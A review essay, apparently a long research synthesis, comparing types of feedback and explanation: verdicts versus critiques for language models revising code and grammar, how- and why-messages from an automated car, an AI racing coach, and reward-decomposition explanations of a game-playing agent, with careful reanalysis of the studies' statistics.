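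In programming, by contrast, a capable model can often find its own mistake. When given only the verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems within five attempts than with five independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the verdict changed the share solved by at most 3.3 points. A reason helps most when the agent could not have worked it out alone, so stronger models may need fewer reasons in programming but still need to be told about hidden requirements.

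A verdict alone can also lead a model to change the wrong things. *CriticGEC* (2026) compares types of feedback for correcting Chinese grammar, using a score that combines the share of corrections that are right with the share of errors found. Full critiques raised the score from 19.0 to 46.4. With only the verdict, the model found slightly more errors but made many more unnecessary changes, because it had no information about where the errors were.

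### Format or information?

Critiques usually differ from verdicts in both wording and content. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, separated the two in 50 short text-adventure games. The model had to write a plan of up to four commands and had four chances to get it right. If a command was impossible, it received one of four messages:

| Message | Qwen (14 billion parameters) | Llama (8 billion) |
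|---|---|---|
| Error message: command 1 is not allowed | 28% | 16% |
| Labelled fields with the location and the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same facts and a list of allowed commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same facts and list, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the list of up to 12 allowed commands. Presenting the same information as labelled fields instead of prose made a difference of two points for one model and none for the other, though it took somewhat fewer attempts.

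The list of allowed commands is closest to advice on what to do next, but it gives only part of the answer, because most of those commands don't win the game. An agent gains a great deal from the list when its options are otherwise hidden, and would presumably gain less if it already knew them.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared six kinds of feedback on 3,914 pieces of faulty code, averaged over five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5:

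| Feedback | Content | Code repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Test results, automatic code checks, the verdict and the informed review | 63.6% |
| Informed review | Advice from a model that could see the correct code | 62.9% |
| Test results | Failed tests and expected outputs | 57.9% |
| Minimal | The code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Automatic code checks | Syntax errors, style problems and possible bugs | 49.2% |
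| Uninformed review | Advice from a model that could not see the correct code | 48.8% |

The two reviews had the same form, but the one written with access to the correct code led to scores 14 points higher. The review written without it led to lower scores than the verdict alone, probably because it sometimes misidentified the faulty part of the code. Untrained critics also lowered performance in *CriticGEC*.

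Informed critics can give the model the solution. *FeedbackEval* does not report how often its reviewer did this, so some of its 14 points may come from copying. *Feedback Friction* (2025) shows critics the correct answer but instructs them to identify the wrong step without revealing the answer. This makes copying less likely, though a detailed hint may still leave little for the model to work out.

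### Combining types of feedback

In Dai and colleagues' comparison, the mixture of four sources beat the informed review alone by only 0.7 points. A combination was much more useful in Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which trains a model by having it reassess its own answers. The model writes a program, reads the feedback, and recalculates the probability of each word it wrote. Each word then gets the weight

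$$A = \log \frac{\pi(\text{word} \mid x, f)}{\pi(\text{word} \mid x)}$$

where $f$ is the feedback and both probabilities also take the preceding words into account. In one example, the model wrote code that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was not to include $n$. If the probability of the piece of code that adds the last number falls from 0.6 to 0.06, its weight is −2.3, and training makes that piece less likely. A single score would have penalised every word of the program equally.

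On competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues then varied the feedback, using error messages, a correct solution that the model itself had found in another attempt, or both:

| Feedback | Accuracy with feedback, before training | Accuracy without feedback, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Own correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
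| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Before training, the combination was no better than the correct solution alone, but after training it was 5.7 points better. A test of immediate revision would not have shown this benefit.

The combination may work by covering more problems. In the researchers' standard prompt, the error output appears only if the model has no correct solution to that problem. If they kept this rule in the comparison, the model rarely or never saw both kinds of information together, because it received a solution for problems it could sometimes solve and an error message for the rest. Wider coverage would be a good reason to collect both, but not evidence that a single explanation should contain both.

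The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was small for the smaller Qwen3 models, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the method than with GRPO.

### Repeating the mistake

In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, adding the failed attempt to the feedback lowered accuracy because it drew the model back towards what it had already written. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) documents a stronger version of this effect in small models that call software tools. After a call failed, all six models became more likely to write exactly the same call again. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call in the text. The error message made repetition slightly more likely in the tool-calling test, perhaps because it repeated the tool's name and the faulty input, but in a code-repair test error messages steered the models slightly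 away from the faulty program.

Larger models also sometimes ignore feedback. Yen and colleagues classified 842 revisions and found that 22% addressed none of the feedback and 44% addressed all of it. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. On tasks with many requirements, even revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed, because the model broke something correct while fixing another problem.

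Feedback on the wrong kind of error can also add errors. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) gives small models separate feedback on calculations, concepts and misread questions in physics problems. Feedback on calculations reduced calculation errors in three of four models. Feedback on misread questions helped a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but led a 3-billion-parameter one to misread more questions.

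## Drivers told how, why or both by an automated car

In 2014, Koo and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how-explanations, why-explanations and their combination for people. They had students drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. The researchers programmed the braking rather than having the car learn it, so the study shows how people respond to an automated car's messages, but not whether they can understand a learned policy. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road more often than drivers who also heard the reason. However, the researchers reported that drivers who heard both felt worst.

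### The experiment

The 64 participants were university students aged 18 to 27, all with driving licences. They sat in part of a real Ford Mustang in front of three large screens and drove a 12-kilometre course through city, suburbs and highway, which took about half an hour. They steered, accelerated and did the ordinary braking themselves. When debris or a jaywalking pedestrian appeared, the car gave a spoken message and braked about a second later. The researchers had the message come before the car braked to give drivers time to respond.

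Each driver belonged to one of four groups:

| | Without the reason | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the action** | No message | "Obstacle ahead" |
| **With the action** | "Car is braking" | "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" |

The car braked automatically for all four groups. With this two-by-two design, researchers can measure the effect of naming the action, the effect of giving the reason, and whether the effect of one depends on whether the other is present (an interaction).

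After the drive, the students rated from 1 to 10 how well "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" described their feelings, and how well "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic light violations, missed stop signs, road-edge excursions and driving time. None of these measures tests driver understanding, although the study's title mentions it. The researchers also did not try to improve anyone's driving skill, unlike those who studied the AI racing coach in the next section.

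### Driving and acceptance

The messages had a significant effect on only one of the six driving measures, road-edge excursions. Drivers who heard "Car is braking" averaged 2.81 excursions, and those who heard the combined message averaged 1.06. Among drivers who were not told the action, hearing the reason made no difference.

People drove better with the message "Obstacle ahead" than with "Car is braking", but no better than with no message. In their abstract, Koo and colleagues attribute better driving to why-messages without limiting the claim to that first comparison. They also call the combined message the safest, but they report no separate test of it against silence. Their evidence therefore supports adding a reason to "Car is braking" more strongly than it supports having the car speak at all.

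Reasons also raised drivers' acceptance of the car. The two groups that heard a reason gave it an average score of 24.32, compared with 21.35 for the two that did not. Koo and colleagues describe these scores as averages of four ratings, but the rating scale ends at 10, so they are probably sums. Dividing by four gives about 6.1 and 5.3 out of 10.

This result doesn't distinguish the effect of the why-message from that of the combination, because both groups contributed to the higher figure. Koo and colleagues also write that drivers preferred the why-message, but no driver heard more than one type of message, so this preference is a difference between the ratings of separate groups.

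### The emotion scores

A more serious problem is that the scores for drivers' feelings don't match the scale the paper describes. Koo and colleagues say the combined message felt worst, with a score of 15.57, and attribute the most positive result, 11.75, to the why-message. But they also say that they reversed the ratings of "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" so that a higher score would mean a more positive feeling. On that scale, the combined message would have felt better than the why-message.

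The printed scores are most likely sums of the original, unreversed ratings. Drivers would then have rated the three negative words at about 5.2 out of 10 after the combined message and 3.9 after the why-message, which agrees with how the researchers describe the results throughout the article. But the researchers could have reversed the ratings and then misread the scores, in which case drivers would have felt best after the combined message. This result is therefore not enough to support the claim that people dislike combined explanations.

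### Checking the significance levels

Koo and colleagues test each result with an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The larger it is, the less likely it is that chance alone produced the result. With four groups and 64 drivers, NIST's *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution* gives cut-offs of 4.001 for the 5% level and 7.077 for the 1% level. Two of the three printed significance levels are too favourable:

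| Result | F | Printed level | Approximate correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons raise acceptance | 4.79 | p < 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Interaction for feelings | 5.90 | p < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Interaction for road-edge excursions | 6.92 | p < 0.01 | 0.011 |

All three results still pass the usual 5% threshold. But testing six driving measures makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.008, and the p-value for the excursions interaction is slightly above that.

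The difference between the how-message and the combination is stronger when tested directly. With standard deviations of 1.68 and 0.92, and assuming 16 drivers in each group, it is

$$\frac{2.81 - 1.06}{\sqrt{(1.68^2 + 0.92^2)/16}} \approx 3.7$$

standard errors. Chance would produce a difference this large in roughly one comparison in 750. Four groups allow six such comparisons on each of six measures, though, so even this result would be borderline after correcting for all 36. It is reasonable evidence that "Car is braking" alone led to worse driving than the combined message, but it needs replication, preferably with drivers of other ages. Koo and colleagues themselves note that older drivers may react more slowly and that a simulator differs from real traffic.

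### Why "Car is braking" might lead to worse driving

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" makes drivers passive. If the car announces that it is handling the situation, drivers may feel less responsible for it and pay less attention to steering, which they still control. The researchers also suggest that drivers who don't know why the car is braking understand the situation on the road less well.

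Neither idea alone explains the results for all four groups. The combined message also announced that the car was braking, so it should have made drivers passive too, but drivers who heard it had the fewest reported excursions. If the problem were a missing reason, drivers who heard nothing should have done worse than those who heard "Obstacle ahead", but they did not.

The two ideas would explain the pattern better together. "Car is braking" may draw the driver's attention to the car when it should be on the road, and "due to obstacle ahead" may direct it back. A driver who hears nothing has no such distraction. The study cannot confirm this explanation, because Koo and colleagues report only the total number of excursions. If the messages caused them, the excursions should cluster around the moments when the car spoke. It would also help to know whether drivers drifted off the road through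 inattention or swerved to avoid an obstacle they had noticed too late.

The why-message also gave drivers more new information than the how-message. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" may have seemed redundant, since drivers were about to feel the car brake. "Obstacle ahead" alerted them to something they might not have seen, so it was a hazard warning as well as an explanation, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Testing a message such as "Car is braking to protect you", which gives a reason without identifying the hazard, would show whether reasons help when they add no information about the road.

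### Was the combined message too much?

Koo and colleagues expected drivers to like the combined message best, but apparently they did not. The researchers argue that the message overloaded drivers, who had to take in the state of the car and the road at the same time. However, they did not measure mental effort. Their index of feelings combines anxiety with annoyance and frustration, so a high score could mean that drivers felt overwhelmed or that they were tired of hearing a seven-word sentence.

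If the combined message overloaded drivers, it did not visibly harm their driving. The message may have been both demanding and useful. Anderson and colleagues' study of combined explanations in a game, covered in a later section, provides more direct evidence on mental load.

The length of the message could also have mattered. At an ordinary speaking rate of about three words a second, the combined message takes more than two seconds, while "Obstacle ahead" takes less than one. If the one-second lead began when the message started, the car began braking before drivers heard the reason. A recording such as "Obstacle ahead, braking" would put the reason first and give nearly the same information in less time.

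Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for safety-critical situations and the why-message for the rest. Their experiment only weakly supports the second recommendation, because the car spoke only when it detected a sudden hazard, not in routine situations such as slowing down for a bend.

### Later studies of messages in cars

In *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found only one that directly compared types of explanation, the 2014 study. They describe the effects of explanations in automated cars as mixed. In another of these experiments, Körber and colleagues (2018) gave people an explanation after the car had asked them to take over. The participants felt that they understood the system better, but they did not trust it significantly more.

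The 2014 team's follow-up, *Understanding driver responses to voice alerts of autonomous car operations* (Koo, Shin and colleagues, 2016), again used a simulator with automatic braking and found that voice alerts strongly affected drivers' experience and their responses to the car. According to Du and colleagues' summary, the alerts reduced anxiety and increased drivers' alertness, sense of control and liking for the car. Du and colleagues list the alerts as "why only" in a table but describe them in the text as telling drivers what the car was about to do, which would make them how-messages in the 2014 study's terms. Under either classification, the follow-up is stronger evidence for alerting drivers before the car acts than for using one type of message.

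Du and colleagues' own experiment also tested the timing of explanations. Each of 32 people rode in a simulated, fully automated car under four conditions: no explanation, an explanation before the car acted, an explanation afterwards, and an explanation followed by a request for approval. People trusted and liked the car more when the explanation came before the action. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ between conditions.

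Du and colleagues say that earlier studies of explanations in automated cars had not measured workload, so the 2014 overload account had no direct evidence at the time. Their result doesn't refute that account, because they tested the timing of explanations and didn't compare how-messages with combined ones. Their participants also didn't have to steer, which left them more attention for listening.

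*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested pictures instead of speech with passengers in vehicles on real roads. A mixed-reality display showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even though the display gave no causes for the car's actions.

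This finding helps interpret the 2014 study, because "Obstacle ahead" is also a report of something the car has perceived. Such information may be useful to people whether or not they take it as a reason. But Kim and colleagues' passengers did not have to drive, and a picture can stay in view longer than the second or two that a spoken message lasts.

*When2Talk* (2026), a study of in-car assistants that start conversations, concludes from earlier research that telling people why the car acts can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. It adds that people's responses depend on the perceived risk, the timing, the difficulty of the driving and their culture. The 2014 experiment held most of these constant, so its ranking of messages may not apply in other conditions, such as to a relaxed passenger on an empty road.

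### Causes, purposes and alternatives

The 2014 study tested only one kind of reason, the circumstance that triggered the braking. Gyevnar and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation for a car's behaviour: mechanistic (what caused it), teleological (what purpose it served) and counterfactual (what would have changed it). They studied which explanations people find satisfying, not which ones help people drive.

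In the first part, 54 people in the United States each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. They were told where a blue car was heading and then answered four questions about it in their own words. One question was for a plain description, and the others were for the three kinds of answer above. Half of the participants were told that the car drove itself.

In the second part, 382 other people each watched one scene and rated 13 of the written answers, on scales from 1 to 5, for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were. The researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. They collected 5,222 evaluations of 986 answers.

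In one scene, the blue car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. These answers to the three questions, in shortened form, received very different quality scores:

| Kind of answer | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Two waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down (4.78) | The crossing influenced it a bit (2.00) |
| Teleological | It acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe (4.80) | It just followed the directions (2.06) |
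| Counterfactual | Without pedestrians, it could have sped up at once (4.33) | It could have kept going and perhaps hit them (2.13) |

On average, people rated mechanistic and teleological answers higher than counterfactual ones, but the estimated advantages were only 0.10 and 0.09. Good and bad answers of the same kind could differ by more than two points. For judging when to trust the car, the advantages were only 0.04 each, and the one for teleological answers could easily have been due to chance.

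The wording of the questions may account for some of the difference. For the mechanistic and teleological questions, people had to explain what the car did. For the counterfactual question, they had to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. Raters then judged every answer as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did, although the counterfactual question was not quite a request for one. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite experiments on simpler systems, such as a program that checks whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones.

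### Did people want to hear the car's purpose?

Gyevnar and colleagues emphasise purpose because raters also gave higher scores to answers they thought referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever question the answers responded to. In the researchers' statistical models, this perceived reference to purpose was the best predictor of both quality and trust. It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself.

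The contrast is smaller in the simple correlations. References to purpose had a correlation of 0.31 with each of the three ratings that make up the quality score, while references to the road layout or traffic laws had correlations of 0.30 to 0.32. Purpose had a stronger association with quality only in models that included all the features together and accounted for differences between raters, scenes and answers. The same people judged both the content and the quality of each answer, so a rater who liked an answer might have judged its content more generously.

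Purpose may have been popular for a simpler reason. The writers knew the blue car's destination, but the raters could not be sure of it from the animation, so an answer that mentioned it gave them new information. As with "Obstacle ahead", people may have valued the missing information more than the kind of explanation that supplied it. Showing the destination to half of the raters would have tested this.

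### How far the two studies agree

The two studies use "how" differently. For mechanistic explanations, Gyevnar and colleagues asked people to explain *how* the car "was influenced", which invites answers such as "there was an obstacle ahead". Koo and colleagues would class that answer as a why-message. Their how-message, "Car is braking", corresponds to a plain description in Gyevnar and colleagues' study. Gyevnar and colleagues did not have anyone rate the descriptions, so their ratings cannot confirm that people prefer reasons to statements of what the car is doing.

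When asked only to describe the car's actions, people still used words of purpose, such as "waited to let the pedestrians cross", in 38% of their answers. Of the answers to the other three questions, 73% contained at least two kinds of explanation. People who explain a car's behaviour in their own words often combine an action with a reason, much as the combined message did.

Raters also gave higher scores to longer answers, especially mechanistic and teleological ones, and to answers that mentioned more causes. This appears to contradict the negative reaction to the combined message in 2014, but the raters were reading at their own pace about a car they were not driving. People who have time to read may welcome detail that would annoy them in the second before an emergency stop.

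## Novice racing drivers taught by an AI coach

In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) had 41 people watch an automated car on a racetrack and then drive themselves. These participants had longer to use what they learned than drivers who hear a message just before an emergency stop, who have about a second. Most received explanations of where the car was going, and two groups were also given the reasons. Spoken instructions brought people closer to the ideal path, but people who received them gained less speed than those who watched without explanations. Adding reasons seemed to prevent this shortfall in speed but produced no clear overall improvement in driving.

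### Who drove and who explained

A reinforcement learning agent drove the coach's car. The researchers trained it with DSAC, a variant of the SAC algorithm, and tuned its rewards for a simulation of Thunderhill Raceway in California. They also used the agent to calculate the ideal *racing line*, the path that lets a driver take the bends with the least loss of time.

The researchers modelled the explanations on four expert drivers rather than training the agent to produce them. They watched videos of two of the experts teaching at the real track and interviewed the other two as they drove the simulated one. A text-to-speech program read the messages aloud. The reasons are therefore the experts' reasons for following the line, and may not correspond to anything inside the agent. That hardly matters to a person learning to race, as long as the reasons are true of cars and bends, but it would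 matter to someone trying to predict what the agent will do on another track.

### Four ways of watching the coach

The participants had held driving licences for at least five years but were new to racing. Each drove a practice lap in a full-motion simulator and then a lap as fast as they could. They then watched the coach drive four laps, the first and last at full speed without explanations. The middle two laps were slower, and each included the same explanations, about eight minutes in all. Afterwards, the participants drove two more laps without help.

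| Group | People | Where to drive | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10 | No message | No message |
| Instructions only | 10 | "Move the car to the left edge of the track" (spoken) | No message |
| All spoken | 11 | Spoken, as above | "Moving to the left will widen the arc of the next turn, preserving momentum" |
| Line and reasons | 10 | A green line on the track | Spoken, as above |

Kaufman and colleagues call the first kind of message "what" and take the distinction partly from the 2014 study of drivers in a car that braked by itself. In that study, the message "Car is braking" reported the car's action. "Move the car to the left edge" instead tells the learner what to do, which makes it closer to the advice that language models receive after a failed attempt.

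The experiment can't show how reasons work by themselves or what they added to the line, because no group heard reasons alone or saw the line without reasons. The instructions dealt with position on the track, and only the reasons dealt with speed, acceleration and lap time, so people who heard the reasons were also taught about more topics.

### Changes in driving

The next table gives the average change for all 41 people, followed by the difference between each group's change and the control group's.

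| Measure | Everyone | Instructions only | All spoken | Line and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from racing line | No significant change | 0.3 m closer (t = −2.3, p < 0.05) | Not significant | 0.3 m closer (t = −2.0, p < 0.05) |
| Lap time | 13.8 s faster (p < 0.001) | 10.3 s less improvement (p = 0.08) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Top speed | 5.7 mph higher (p < 0.001) | 9.0 mph less improvement (p < 0.01) | Not significant | Not significant |
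| Acceleration | 1.3 m/s² higher (p < 0.001) | 1.6 m/s² less improvement (p < 0.01) | Not significant | Not significant |

The control group moved further from the racing line, while the other three groups moved closer to it. Watching a good driver was apparently not enough to teach the line, which often runs along the edge of the track, where everyday drivers rarely go.

No kind of explanation made drivers significantly faster than no explanation did. Drivers became faster on average, but all the groups watched the coach, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of watching from that of practice. Practice alone can help a great deal. In *SimCoachCorpus* (Sumner, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), novices who practised in another racing simulator without a coach for about 90 minutes cut their average lap from 125 to 96 seconds.

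The instructions-only group may not have gained any top speed. If the two groups given reasons gained as much as the control group, then those three groups each gained about 8 mph and the instructions-only group lost about 1 mph. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people who heard only about position concentrated on it. A slower car is also easier to keep on a chosen path, so some of this group's improvement on the line may come from slower driving. The line-and-reasons group's improvement is more impressive because it was similar in distance and came without a significant loss of speed.

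### Did the reasons or the medium make the difference?

The two groups with spoken instructions differed only in whether they also heard reasons. The loss of speed and the improvement on the racing line were both significant in the group that heard only instructions, and neither was significant in the group that also heard reasons. Kaufman and colleagues compared each group with the control group but report no direct test between the two instructed groups, so these results do not establish that adding reasons made a difference.

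The reasons may therefore have shifted people's attention from the racing line to speed, but there is no sign that they improved driving overall. An instruction about speed without a reason, such as "brake later", might have shifted attention in the same way.

The effect of the medium is also uncertain. Both groups given reasons heard the same ones, but only the group that saw the green line got significantly closer to it than the control group. That result barely passes the usual threshold: with 35 degrees of freedom, the absolute value of t must exceed 2.03 for p to fall below 0.05, and the printed value is 2.0. The researchers also removed extreme values from this analysis when a car had gone far off the track. With such a small margin, the choice of which values to remove could determine whether the result is significant.

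The green line also contains more information than the spoken instructions, because it marks an exact position at every point, whereas "the left edge" is approximate. Kaufman and colleagues think this precision helped, because listeners had to translate each phrase into a place on the road. To separate the effect of precision from the effect of using a picture, they could have tested an equally vague picture, such as an arrow pointing left.

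Data on a human coach support the idea that positions are hard to convey in speech. Sumner and colleagues had annotators rate, from 1 to 7, how well students followed 8,052 of the coach's spoken comments. Students followed instructions about track position least well. In the researchers' statistical model, ratings for position started about 0.3 points below those for braking, and the gap grew to about 0.8 points by the 21st lap.

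Speech may suit other content better. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared spoken explanations, written explanations and no explanations for people working with an agent on a fast task. People with spoken explanations improved 2.4 times as fast as those with none, though both groups reached the same peak performance. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.151), so this is only a hint that people whose eyes are busy would rather hear an explanation than read it.

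### Mental effort, confidence and trust

Kaufman and colleagues measured cognitive load with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Straight after watching the coach, the all-spoken group had the highest average (14.2), followed by the instructions-only group (14.0), the control group (13.1) and the line-and-reasons group (11.9). This order fits the idea that too much speech overloads people, but the differences were not significant. The 2.3-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is less than one standard error, even if the spreads the paper labels as standard errors are really standard deviations, as seems likely.

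Two findings about load and learning are hard to reconcile. People with the highest load after watching made less progress towards the racing line than those in the middle third. But people with the highest load *before* watching made more progress than those with the lowest, perhaps because they had more to learn.

Confidence, self-rated expertise and trust all rose, with no significant differences between groups:

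| Rating | Scale | Average rise, all groups | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the coach | 1–5 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Trust in automated vehicles | 1–5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Own racing expertise | 1–5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Confidence in racing | 0–10 | 1.4 | 6.6 |

There is thus no evidence that any format of explanation caused these increases. Across all groups, including the one that heard nothing, 90% of people agreed that the coach was helpful. People who trusted the coach most moved closer to the racing line than those who trusted it least, but the researchers did not manipulate trust, so trust may not have caused the improvement.

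A five-question quiz about the racing line gave a more objective measure of understanding. The line-and-reasons group tended to score higher than the control group (p = 0.06) and the instructions-only group (p = 0.10), but neither difference was significant. The researchers gave the quiz only at the end, so they could not check whether the groups started with similar knowledge.

### When reasons were useful and when they were too much

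In interviews, people in the instructions-only group asked for reasons. One said that without knowing why the car moved as it did, they "couldn't generalize". An instruction to move left applies to one bend, but a learner who knows that a wider arc preserves momentum can work out where to go at the next bend.

The all-spoken group received these reasons and found the amount of information "overwhelming", even though the instructions and reasons never overlapped, the coach had slowed down, and nobody had to drive while listening. The line-and-reasons group heard the same reasons and did not complain of being overwhelmed.

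People seem to have struggled when a sentence about momentum began while they were still working out where "the left edge" was. Once the green line showed them where to go, they could listen to the reason. The reasons alone were therefore probably not too long or too fast.

These interviews help explain the results, but they are weak evidence about which format works best, because each person experienced only one format and every group wanted something more. The control group wanted instructions and reasons, many people with spoken instructions wanted a visible line, and people who had the line wanted pictures to help with braking and acceleration.

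### What groups of ten can show

With ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. It would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. Detecting one that size reliably would take about 64 people per group. The all-spoken group didn't improve significantly, but with so few people that doesn't show that spoken reasons fail.

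The positive results should also be read with caution. Comparing three groups with the control group on four driving measures takes 12 tests, and a simple correction for that many tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The only difference that meets this threshold is a disadvantage of giving instructions alone, as that group's top speed increased less than the control group's (p ≈ 0.002).

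Kaufman (2025) reprints the study in the dissertation *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* and says that it identifies "optimal communication strategies" for learning. The data are too limited to support that claim, but they are good reason to run a larger experiment with a line-only group and a reasons-only group.

### During the drive or after it?

A learner could also receive reasons after driving, when there is more time to think. In *From Dashboards to Dialogue* (Costa, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people drove in a simulator and reviewed their laps under two conditions. One provided video and driving data, and the other added a conversational coach, based on a large language model, that gave spoken feedback after each lap. With the coach, drivers improved more in lap time, average speed and steering control over the short term. They also found the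 review more useful and satisfying, though they felt slightly more nervous.

This is evidence that talking through a lap afterwards works better than leaving drivers alone with their data. It does not show that reasons work better after a drive than during it, because nobody received the same feedback while driving. The study also doesn't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of other things a personal coach provides, such as picking out which mistake to fix.

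In Sumner and colleagues' data, the human coach could choose when to speak. During the drive, the coach said about 60 sentences per lap, or more than one every two seconds. Most were short commands such as "brake now", and only 9% were commentary. Longer conversation came between laps. The 15 coached drivers did not report significantly more mental load than the 14 who practised alone, so frequent speech does not necessarily overwhelm people if it is brief and well timed.

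It is less clear whether this style of coaching taught more than practice did. Coached drivers averaged 2.46 metres from the racing line and uncoached drivers 3.01, but most of that gap existed before the coaching started (2.50 against 2.97). The coached drivers' lap times improved by a larger percentage, but they had started 20 seconds slower and were still about 4 seconds slower at the end.

Kaufman and colleagues tested people without help, but within the same hour, and research on other motor skills gives a reason to test them again later. *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* reports that feedback during a movement generally improves performance during practice more than feedback afterwards, but can make learners rely on it too much. *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance in physical education*, a review, reports that frequent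 feedback may bring no advantage in tests given after a delay or on a new task.

An AI coach can also learn when to hold back. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for drone racing. At each moment it blends an expert program's command $a^*$ with the learner's command $a^L$:

$$a = \lambda a^* + (1-\lambda)a^L$$

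When $\lambda$ is 0.25, for example, and the expert would turn by 20 degrees but the learner turns by 8, the drone turns by 11. Reinforcement learning sets $\lambda$ separately for each control. The coach is rewarded when a simulated learner's skill rises, so it may let the learner fail if the learner can learn from it. In a study with 33 people, who also received spoken instructions and visual cues, 40 minutes of this coaching cut lap times by 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaching methods. Reinforcement learning produced the drone coach's teaching strategy, whereas the racing coach had learned only to drive.

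## Combining two explanations of a game-playing agent

The racing coach's reasons came from human experts, but a game-playing agent can also supply explanations drawn from its own calculations. Several experiments have tested whether two kinds of these explanations work better than one. In the 2020 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, only people who saw two kinds described the agent significantly better than people who saw none, and they did not predict its moves more reliably. In one later pair of studies, a second explanation raised scores by about a third or more, but in other later studies it added little.

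### A tank with four targets

The 124 participants were students with no training in AI. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game that the researchers had built. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of the objects, such as forts, cities and other tanks, in the four quadrants of a map. It gained points when enemies took damage and lost points when it or its friends did. Its remaining health carried over to the next map.

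At each decision point, people first predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw its move, together with the explanation for their group:

| Group | People | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 31 | None |
| Maps | 31 | One row of saliency maps |
| Bars | 32 | Reward bars for each possible attack |
| Both | 30 | Reward bars and four rows of saliency maps |

After the last decision, participants described in their own words how the agent decides. They had predicted each move without seeing its explanation, so explanations could help only if participants learned something general from the earlier ones.

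To make the saliency maps, a program changed one feature of one object at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or altering an object's health by 30%. The more this changed the agent's estimate of its future reward, the brighter the object appeared. The maps don't show the direction of the change, so a bright fort on the health map indicates that the fort's health mattered but doesn't show whether good health made it a more or less attractive target.

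### Splitting up the expected reward

The bars come from reward decomposition. An ordinary agent estimates a single number for each action, the return $Q(s,a)$. This agent estimates a separate return for each of six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the tank can attack a big fort or a small one, and that only four types of reward matter:

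| Type of reward | Attack big fort | Attack small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 100 | 130 | −30 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −20 | −65 | +45 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −30 | −35 | +5 |
| **Total** | **120** | **90** | **+30** |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the big fort. The separate estimates show that the agent estimates it will destroy less by attacking the big fort, but also do much less harm to its friends. Saulières describes two ways to present such a comparison. The first shows all the differences, as in the last column. The second, called the minimal sufficient explanation, shows only the advantages needed to outweigh the disadvantages. Here one advantage is enough, because the +45 for friendly forts damaged exceeds the −30.

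The estimates for attacking an enemy fort can include harm to friends because they cover all the agent's later moves, and on a later map it might have only friends to attack. A big fort does more damage to the tank, which will then probably die before it reaches such a map. The participant with the highest-scoring description, who saw both explanations, worked this out.

The agent also overestimated the danger of damaging friends, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". It learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. During training, some of these random actions hit friends, so the estimates for friendly damage stayed very negative, even though the trained agent attacked a friend only when it had no alternative.

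Neither format is purely a how- or a why-explanation. The maps show what the agent attended to, which is part of how it works. The bars show what it expected to gain or lose, which is close to a purpose ("what for?"), but they also show how it adds up these estimates to choose an action.

### Describing the agent

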